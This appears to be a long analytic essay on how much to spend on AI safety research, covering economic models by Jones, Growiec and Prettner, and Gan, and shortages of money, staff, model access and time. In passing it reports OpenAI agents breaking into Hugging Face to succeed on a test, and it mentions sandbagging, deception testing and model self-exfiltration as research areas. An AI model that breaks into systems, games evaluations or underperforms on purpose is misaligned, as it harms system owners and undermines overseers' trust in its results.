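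In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies growth, applied the same $10 million value to AI. He calculated that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that amount, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to pay more.

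Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back economic activity enough to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

The comparison with the pandemic also fits slowing AI down better than funding research. During the pandemic people reduced the danger mostly by going out less, and the nearest equivalent would be to delay dangerous systems. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slower development and a focus on narrow AI for uses such as medical research among the possible ways to reduce the risk. Even where his calculations justify spending a large sum, they don't show that the money should go to research.

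Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. According to Platypus Economics, whose author is a friend of his, he wrote the paper before the move.

### Jones's model

The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much people should spend, Jones built a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person should spend on safety until the last dollar adds no more to expected future life than it takes from enjoyment today. Giving up a second tenth of one's income hurts more than giving up the first, so each additional dollar spent on safety takes away more enjoyment than the one before.

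The benefit also shrinks as they spend more. If people spend *x*, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's main case, the risk starts at 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it, so at least 0.5 percent always remains. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 percent.

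With these values, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
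| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 13 percent.

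The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. For example, if the starting risk in the main case were 0.1 percent, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

### A problem with the units

A simple check casts doubt on the 15.8 percent. Spending that share for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 at today's income. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the spending would cost about four times as much as the benefit is worth. The starting assumption has the same problem, since spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

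The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's risk equation measures income in units of ten years of GDP, but he enters the value of a life as 180, which is its value in single years of consumption. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. In the main case, correcting the error has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten, so the corrected answers can be read from Jones's own results. A 1 percent risk justifies no spending, as he found for a 0.1 percent risk. A 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The correction would also reduce the justified spending to zero in most of the random runs.

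Jones uses the same values in his August 2025 slides, where he calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion. With the units corrected, that much spending is justified only for someone who puts the risk above 2.4 percent or thinks money reduces it more effectively than Jones assumed. Many AI researchers do put the risk that high. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, although respondents were considering AI's long-run effects rather than the next ten years. For researchers with such estimates, the corrected model still justifies a very large effort. If someone thinks the risk is 1 percent, the case for that effort depends on finding safety measures that work much better than Jones assumed.

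### Growth against catastrophe

Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business also ask whether anyone should. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over the main decisions and growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent a year, but people may die out.

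The planner's choice depends mostly on how much people who are already rich gain from extra consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, well-being is 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*), where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. Someone who consumes 100 times the minimum has a well-being of 1.8, and someone who consumes 10,000 times the minimum has a well-being of 1.98. Well-being never reaches 2, so even very fast growth adds little for people who are already comfortable, and they have a great deal to lose.

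In their preferred case, Growiec and Prettner assume a risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, and they discount future well-being by 3 percent a year. The planner should then accept the AI future only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If risk aversion is 1 instead, the planner should accept a chance of up to 45 percent. Jones found a similar gap in earlier work. People would accept a 33 percent risk in the unlimited case, but only 2 percent or less when they are more risk-averse. However, he also found that even very risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI halved the death rate from other causes, because someone who would otherwise die of cancer gains years of life as well as wealth.

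Growiec and Prettner calculate what the planner would pay for safety using a risk aversion of 1, because at higher values the planner would refuse the AI future or give up almost everything to make it safe. They consider a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance that AI which seemed safe destroys humanity 50 years later. To remove both risks completely, the planner would give up at least 12 percent of consumption every year, forever. That lowest figure assumes slow growth and a high discount rate. The figure is 25 percent with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, and 98 percent with the fastest growth and the most patient planner.

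The size of these figures is easier to understand with only the immediate risk. For a risk *p*, the share of consumption the planner would give up is then

1 − exp[−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/ρ)]

where *g* is the growth rate and ρ the discount rate. The term ln *C* reflects the life people have now, and *g*/ρ reflects the riches they expect. With *g* at 30 percent and ρ at 3 percent, the second term is 10, so about half of what the planner pays for is growth that has not happened yet. Someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary growth would pay much less.

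The value of *C* matters too. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. An American consumes about that many dollars a year, so the minimum would be about one dollar a year. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, the share they would give up to remove an immediate 1 percent risk falls from 19 to 14 percent, which is still large. The risk they should tolerate changes far more, rising from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5, because people with 100 times the minimum still have something to gain from growth. The claim that a sensible planner would accept almost no risk therefore depends much more on *C* than the willingness to pay does.

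Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety and alignment research. But their model has no equation that links research spending to risk. Instead, they calculate the most a planner would pay for perfect safety, which is not available.

### Dividing a company's computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does include such a link. In his model, a frontier developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and paying customers. A regulator can move computing power into safety but must limit what customers lose and may not delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he checked the output himself.

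At full speed, the developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumes these shares, but he notes that Anthropic reported using about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. After 18 months at full speed, the developer's systems surpass the top human experts. Gan takes his main estimate of the danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of losing control of AI during those months is 75 percent.

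Each addition to safety researchers' knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the normal 5 percent share, they learn enough to halve the danger in about eight months. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing power, for instance when the developer studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent.

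Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, so the regulator should shift safety work earlier. Customers also lose less from early safety work, because models are weaker and chips scarcer at that stage. With this timing, and a loss to customers equal to about two months of average service, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

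Extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking a unit from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking one from customers, because it gives safety researchers extra time before each new capability arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, they would lose more from the delay than from giving up computing power now. They would lose less from the delay if the chips were of no use to them. The two losses are equal when customers would get 63.5 percent of computing power once the research is finished.

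Whether capability research is the cheaper source of computing for safety research also depends on how much it already uses. Gan calculates that it is cheaper when it uses more than 64 percent of the computing, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers.

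These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety research works well. Gan based his estimate of its effectiveness on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a stricter regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, slower capability research would in itself raise the risk, because people would live with risky systems for longer without learning enough to make up for it.

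The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that a regulator can see how the developer uses its chips, and that there is only one developer, with a deadline representing its rivals. Competition could change the answer considerably. Gan's companion papers apply the same approach to competing developers and to agreements between countries, and Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race in which developers need to reach a fixed level of safety.

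Gan and Jones make very different assumptions about how much must be given up to make AI safer. In Gan's model, giving up about two months of one developer's services roughly halves the danger. Two months of Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $8 billion, but Gan's measure of services isn't money, and the services would be worth more by the time they were given up. In Jones's model, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces the risk by a quarter. Neither paper shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

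### A worked example

A simple illustration shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that spending *x* in total lowers the risk from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−*x*/*k*). The number *k* describes how expensive safety is, and halving the risk costs about 0.69*k*. Let *V* be the value of all the lives at stake. People should choose the *x* that makes the sum of spending and expected loss as small as possible:

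*x* + *V p*₀e^(−*x*/*k*)

An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. At the best level the two are equal, so (*V p*₀/*k*)e^(−*x*/*k*) = 1, which gives

*x** = *k* ln(*V p*₀/*k*)

If *k* is greater than *V p*₀, even the first dollar is wasted, so the best spending is zero. Valuing each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States at $10 million gives a *V* of $3,400 trillion. The table shows the best total spending for different values of *k* and *p*₀.

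| *k* | Cost of halving the risk | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7 billion | $58 billion | $81 billion | $104 billion |
| $100 billion | $69 billion | $353 billion | $583 billion | $813 billion |
| $1 trillion | $693 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $6.9 trillion | 0 | $12 trillion | $35 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $35 trillion | 0 | 0 | $96 trillion |

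The largest sums are unrealistic because the formula doesn't account for how much harder each further payment would be to bear. When safety is cheap, people who disagree about the risk by a factor of 100 should still want to spend similar amounts. At a *k* of $10 billion, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should spend more than half as much as someone who puts it at 10 percent. Both should spend until the same tiny risk remains, but the more worried person starts from a higher estimate. When safety is expensive, the same disagreement can mean that one person should spend nothing and the other should spend more than the country produces in a year.

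The amount also rises and then falls as safety gets more expensive. At a 1 percent risk, it peaks at about $12.5 trillion and drops to zero once *k* passes $34 trillion. A person can therefore believe the danger is serious and still reasonably oppose more research if she thinks research adds very little safety.

Strictly, the formula then implies that society should spend nothing, which isn't the steady position. To justify a small but constant effort, one can add the limit from Jones's model, under which research can remove only part of the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent, research can remove a hundredth of it, and *k* for that part is $100 million. The best total spending is then about $1 billion, after which the risk is still 9.9 percent. Someone who believes this thinks the danger is enormous and that there is little more research can do to reduce it.

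### The objections and the economists' replies

Critics can object that the amount people would pay to remove a risk does not measure the return on research. A patient may be willing to pay $100,000 for a cure, but that is no reason to give $100,000 to a doctor who doesn't have one. The objection applies fully to Growiec and Prettner. Jones and Gan include a return on research, but they had to guess its size.

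Growiec and Prettner reply that the world must be investing too little in safety, because it spends almost nothing compared with what the planner would pay. The value of life partly supports this reply, since spending $1 billion on safety is worthwhile if it saves 100 lives in expectation. For a population of 340 million Americans, that means lowering the risk of extinction by only three in ten million. Competent research costing $1 billion could plausibly achieve that. But no one could measure such a small change, and some of the research might also speed up dangerous capabilities and raise the risk by just as much.

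The inputs are another weak point. Economists can cite surveys on the size of the risk, though the answers differ widely. No survey offers even a rough consensus on how much spending would reduce that risk. Jones drew his values from ranges he considered plausible, so the 8.1 percent average reflects his assumptions more than evidence. In each run he also found the best spending for someone who knows the risk and the effectiveness of spending exactly, but governments have to choose one budget without knowing either.

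Economists can answer that uncertainty is no reason to wait, and the worked example supports them. If there is a 10 percent chance that *k* is $100 billion and a 90 percent chance that research achieves nothing, the best spending at a 1 percent risk falls only from $583 billion to $353 billion. Even a 1 percent chance that research works would justify about $122 billion. A government could also spend a small part of the sum first, see what researchers learn, and then decide whether to continue, though it would have to judge their progress without being able to observe the risk itself.

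That answer invites the objection that small probabilities of vast losses dominate these calculations. If a 1 percent chance of success against a 1 percent risk is worth $122 billion, then almost any extinction scenario that nobody can disprove can justify a large budget. Anyone who considers catastrophic misalignment speculative, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can object that the risk estimate is a guess and that multiplying it by $3,400 trillion doesn't make it better supported.

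Jones can fairly say that his case doesn't depend on enormous numbers. He leaves out the trillions of possible future people whom other writers count to justify spending on even the smallest risks. His model's results can also be against spending, as they were in a third of his runs before any correction. The risks he considers are mostly between 0.1 and 2 percent, and people routinely pay to avoid much smaller ones. These points are a good reply for someone who has reasons to believe in a risk of that size, but they don't address the effect of research, where the calculation may still depend on changes of a few parts in ten million.

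The value of a life may be unreliable at this scale. Economists estimate it from small risks to individuals, and most people could not pay $10 million to escape certain death. Jones partly deals with this by assuming that each further sacrifice of income hurts more. Growiec and Prettner point out that the value could also be too low, because when one person dies, others can still have children and carry on, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to do so. A society might therefore reasonably pay more to avoid a 1 percent chance that all its members die together than to avoid a separate 1 percent chance of death for each of them.

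A project that saves a life for just under $10 million is worth its cost but may not be the best use of the money. If governments can still find measures as cheap as airbags, which save a life for $1.2 million, AI safety research has to match that price. Each $1 billion would then need to save about 830 expected lives instead of 100, which means lowering the risk by about 2.5 in a million. That is still a very small change, and anyone who thinks the danger is real and that research helps will probably expect it to meet the higher standard too.

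## Whether more research is what is missing

Economists have had to guess the return on another dollar of safety research, which depends on what is holding researchers back. A grant leads to progress quickly when a good group lacks the money to hire. It achieves much less when there is nobody suitable to hire, when the group can't study the best models, or when its results will come after the systems they were meant for. People in the field point to shortages of money, staff, model access and time, and some of these are much worse in some places than in others.

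### Money

The clearest shortage of money is in China. In October 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, published an essay by a writer who had lived in Beijing and thought the main bottleneck for AI safety there was "not ideological but material". The writer had met plenty of talented people who would have loved to work on safety full time, but this country of 1.4 billion people had only a handful of positions outside underfunded doctoral programmes.

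China has more than 500 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field of AI safety research, but the law makes that difficult. Charities must work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so donors mostly choose causes the state already approves of, and health and education received 62 percent of donations in 2023. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system. In the years after that rule took effect, many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad to raising 80 to 90 percent of it at home. Even a rich American foundation would have trouble getting money to a new safety institute in Beijing.

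The Chinese government pays for some of the work instead. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has a safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier safety research. But it also trains its own models, so safety is only part of its job. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who work elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. State funding probably also limits which questions researchers study, because a young researcher in a state institute can't easily spend years on an idea that no official considers important.

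The essay relies on the writer's experience, private conversations and charity statistics. It gives no count of people who would take a safety job if offered one, and it acknowledges that technical safety research in China is still growing. The case for a funding shortage is therefore stronger for independent organisations than for Chinese safety research as a whole.

Western groups may soon have the opposite problem. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 to $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects well over $1 billion in 2027 as employees of newly listed AI companies start giving away their wealth. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

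Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, doubts that policy groups in Washington can use such sums well. Only a few advocacy organisations have the staff, political committees and contacts in Congress to spend that much, and they mostly use the same tactics. His example is a draft federal law that would have strengthened safety rules for the most capable models but overridden many state laws on AI. The leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a congresswoman who had proposed it. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks a group with different views might have persuaded people to consider it seriously, but no such group existed. New donors can therefore either fund the existing groups and risk a backlash or keep their money.

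Political spending can provoke opponents into spending more, but a grant for interpretability research is unlikely to. Several research groups can also work on the same problem without agreeing on a position. But a research group can still grow too fast. As a rough calculation, suppose giving rises from about $425 million, the middle of the ChinaTalk range, to $1 billion, and each new researcher costs $200,000 a year. The extra $575 million would pay for almost 2,900 people, nearly three times the roughly 1,000 counted at safety organisations outside the frontier developers in 2025. Nobody could train that many newcomers in a year, so funders would have to spend much of the money on computing power or higher salaries, or save it for later.

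### People, and what they should work on

*Expert Survey*, which divides technical safety research into 105 areas, is the best available guide to what more money could do for research groups. It assumes that the field lacks money, skilled researchers and a clear idea of which work reduces risk most, and it was meant to help with the last of these. It did not ask respondents which shortage was worst, so it can't be used to rank the three.

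Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on the areas being rated. Fifty-three of them rated at least one area, and they rated about five on average. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. The team multiplied each area's average importance and tractability ratings to get a promise score out of 25.

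| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of the situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
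| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |

So few people rated each area that the exact order means little. If one more expert had rated the top area's importance at the middle of the scale, the area's score would have fallen to about 19.1, putting it joint fourth. The team could not rank 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them. The general pattern is more reliable. Testing and monitoring take most of the top places, traditional machine-learning theory is near the bottom, and the five areas on which raters agreed most all involve testing, monitoring or detection.

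Fifty-two of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or better for both importance and tractability. Respondents rated the areas they knew, which were often their own, and few researchers will say that $10 million would do nothing for their field. Some areas still scored low on tractability. Limiting who and what can reach a model scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. The team thinks that such security work needs larger programmes lasting several years.

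Giving $10 million to each of the 15 areas that the team lists as most promising would cost $75 million a year for two years. That is a little over a quarter of the rough estimate for all safety spending outside the companies, so these experts evidently think the field could use a moderate increase well. But they judged each area separately. If a funder paid for all 15 at once, the new projects would compete for the same people, and nobody asked what a second $10 million would achieve.

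The shortage of people is partly due to a lack of money. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. There are many experienced machine-learning researchers, but a lot of them work on capabilities at companies that pay far more than a nonprofit can.

Anthropic has recently shown how quickly such people can move. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work within a few months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others. If all of these transfers go ahead, they will add more people than the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March. The Straits Times describes the new work as security and monitoring, so much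 of it is probably engineering rather than research. Even so, these people didn't need several years of doctoral training first. Much of the shortage seems to depend on where a few companies assign their existing staff, which an outside funder can do little about.

Uncertainty about direction is harder to relieve this way. A hundred capable engineers can work through a list of known security faults, but they can't make much progress where nobody agrees what a solution would look like. In the 2025 survey, experts disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms, as opposed to how to test for danger. Funders could pay for several competing approaches and stop the ones that fail. This costs more than backing a single winner, but funders don't have to know the winner in advance.

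### Access to closed models

Researchers outside the frontier developers can usually study a closed model only as customers. They can send it questions, measure how often it gives dangerous answers, and build agents that run on it. They generally can't inspect the numbers that make up the model, follow its computation as it answers, see what it was trained on, or compare versions from different stages of training. The public version may also refuse requests that the underlying model could fulfil, so an outsider who tests its hacking ability may learn only how well the refusals work.

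These limits affect some kinds of research much more than others. A team that has a customer's access to a model, and enough money to pay for using it, can develop tools for monitoring agents. But the team needs the model itself to check whether a method for reading its internal states gives correct answers. Searching for hidden abilities often requires the model itself too, because one way to find out whether a model is underperforming on purpose is to train it a little further on the task and see whether its score jumps. Researchers can do all of this on models that anyone can download, but they can't be sure that the results hold for more capable closed models.

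One respondent to the 2025 survey thought the best way to support work on predicting new abilities would be to let independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models. The survey team recommends subsidising access to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a handful of companies own most of the models that could provide this insight.

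Anthropic has since opened part of it. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that it had begun working with them. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators come from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An ordinary customer could not have measured that, because it depends on how the company's staff work.

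The evaluators check whether Anthropic follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and don't pursue their own research questions as a university group would. A company has good reasons to limit who can see inside its models, since a stolen copy could be misused and a rival would pay well for the details. But it could let visiting researchers work on its premises, or give them full access to a model it no longer sells. If those researchers quickly found things that years of customer access had not revealed, funders would know that access had been the tighter limit on research.

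### What twice the effort would buy

No survey directly estimates how much faster safety research would go with more people or money. The nearest substitute is from 2022, when AI Impacts again asked how much less AI capabilities would have advanced over a decade with smaller inputs. The example for researchers was a field of 500 people instead of 1,000, all of the same quality, and the example for funding was a laboratory with $10 million a year instead of $20 million.

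The median answer was 25 percent less progress with half the researchers and 35 percent less with half the funding. If progress is proportional to an input raised to a fixed power *a*, then halving the number of researchers gives

0.5ᵃ = 0.75, so *a* = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.42

The same calculation for funding gives ln 0.65 / ln 0.5, or about 0.62. Doubling an input then multiplies progress by 2ᵃ.

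| Change over the past decade | Median loss of progress | Implied exponent | Progress if the input doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 | 1.33 times |
| Half the funding | 35% | 0.62 | 1.54 times |
| Hardware costs falling by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% | 0.66 | 1.58 times |
| Half the work on training data | 50% | 1.00 | 2 times |

In the hardware row, doubling means a dollar buys twice as much computing power. Respondents evidently thought cheap computing and data had mattered more than the number of researchers. That may also explain why funding has a larger exponent than people, since money pays for computers and data as well as salaries.

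All of these figures concern capabilities, and adding researchers could affect safety research quite differently. Safety is a smaller and younger field, so the next researcher may find an important problem that nobody has worked on, which would make the exponent larger. But Ord's point that some research has to happen in sequence suggests a smaller exponent. Safety researchers also often lack the test scores that usually show capability researchers whether an idea has worked, so a larger field may produce more papers without anyone knowing which of them reduce risk.

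Even the estimates for capabilities research have problems. Respondents had no unit in which to measure progress, and they were asked about halving an input, so the figures for doubling assume that the same power law holds in both directions. The answers still make it clear that most AI researchers don't expect progress to keep pace with headcount. Doubling the rate of progress by hiring alone would take about 5.3 times as many researchers if the exponent is 0.42.

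### AI agents as researchers

Safety research would need fewer people if AI systems could do much of it. In an August 2026 experiment by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents mitigated ten alignment failures, and the team compared the agents with 28 human researchers on seven of them. The agents' ability to mitigate real failures matters to anyone who thinks the field has too few researchers. However, seven tasks are few, and such a comparison requires experimenters to choose the failures in advance and have a way to tell whether a remedy works. Much of the difficulty in safety research is in noticing a failure that nobody has described and deciding what would prove that it is gone.

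Agents did worse when they had to judge what a good result was. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may be too harsh on a machine's attempt at their own question. The questions also came from AI research in general. Still, the two studies are consistent with agents being good at carrying out a well-defined task and poor at deciding whether to believe the result.

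If that is so, agents relieve the shortage of programmers but increase the need for computing power and for people with good judgment. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of each project choosing the question and checking the answer. Even if agents did everything else instantly, she could finish only five times as many projects. If they did the rest ten times as fast, she could finish about 3.6 times as many, provided she could afford the computing power. She may also need to check their work more carefully than a colleague's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to succeed on a test, and such an agent might find a way to make a safety method look successful.

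The same agents speed up capability research. The near doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic was in improving models, and no comparable measurement exists for safety research. If agents help both kinds of research equally, safety researchers will have done as much work by the time a given model appears as they would have without agents, but in about half the time. Training a researcher, passing a law or holding a public debate will still take as long as it does now. If agents are more useful for capability research because its results are easier to score, safety research will fall further behind.

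Anthropic is testing a rule meant to shift the balance toward safety research. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that sets a new high in performance, it will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reports that staff may use the model for safety and security research during those days if they have confirmed that it is safe to use inside the company. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about an eighth of the time between models, and a 90-day wait would take up three quarters. Safety researchers would benefit from the wait only if they had enough computing power to use the model heavily during that time.

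### Time

Some of the people who fear AI most think safety research can't be finished in time, whatever its budget. MIRI, a Berkeley institute that had worked on alignment since about 2003, is the clearest example. In 2017 it began a new research programme that involved much more engineering. In April 2020 it announced its largest grant yet, $7.7 million over two years. That December its leaders wrote that the programme had "largely failed", so a lack of money probably wasn't the cause.

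In an update from its chief executive, MIRI (2024) explains that in 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities and kept research as a smaller part of its work. Its chief aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people until they understand such systems far better and can secure them. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some of them more than they had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the institute's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

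MIRI called policy efforts like its new plan "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of even less promising. Its judgment about research also depends on two claims that outsiders may doubt: that the field mostly works on topics that have little to do with the central difficulties of alignment, and that very capable systems will probably cause human extinction unless someone solves those difficulties first. If both are true, hiring more people to do what the field already does would achieve little. But a reader who doubts either claim may think the failure of MIRI's programme shows only that MIRI chose the wrong approach.

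Some of the institute's staff disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to help governments set safety standards and to persuade regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at the companies. By contrast, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds. They would also value additional years, but would not spend them on more alignment research of the usual kind.

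In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder version of the argument about time. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The CNN report by Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated this request by presenting it as a demand for slower development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, correctly read the statement as a call to prepare for coordination, and thought this was why so many people could sign.

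The signatories had very different reasons for signing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. The signatures are evidence of worry about the speed of progress, but they don't show that more than 1,000 insiders think time is scarcer than research.

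Amodei signed the statement, and in September he called directly for slower improvement in capabilities. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, longer testing and more careful operations, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

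Because of that condition, a slowdown could not replace research. If companies delay new models but nobody studies the existing ones, the same dangers will remain when the delay ends. A delay with the present amount of research would still help, because researchers would keep working. Suppose the present field needs twelve years to solve some safety problem, and dangerous systems will arrive in five. The table shows how much of the work would be complete when they arrive, and how much a two-year delay would add, using the exponent of 0.42 from the questions about capability research.

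| Researchers | Systems arrive in five years | Systems arrive in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Present number | 42% | 58% |
| Twice as many | 56% | 78% |
| Four times as many | 74% | Finished |

In this example, two extra years are worth about as much as twice the researchers, and only a large increase in researchers combined with the delay finishes the work. Finishing in five years without the delay would take about eight times as many people. The exponent may be wrong for safety research, and a real problem may not yield to steady effort. But whatever the exact figures, as long as extra researchers bring diminishing returns, relying on hiring to meet a short deadline takes many more people, while a longer deadline makes each new researcher more useful.

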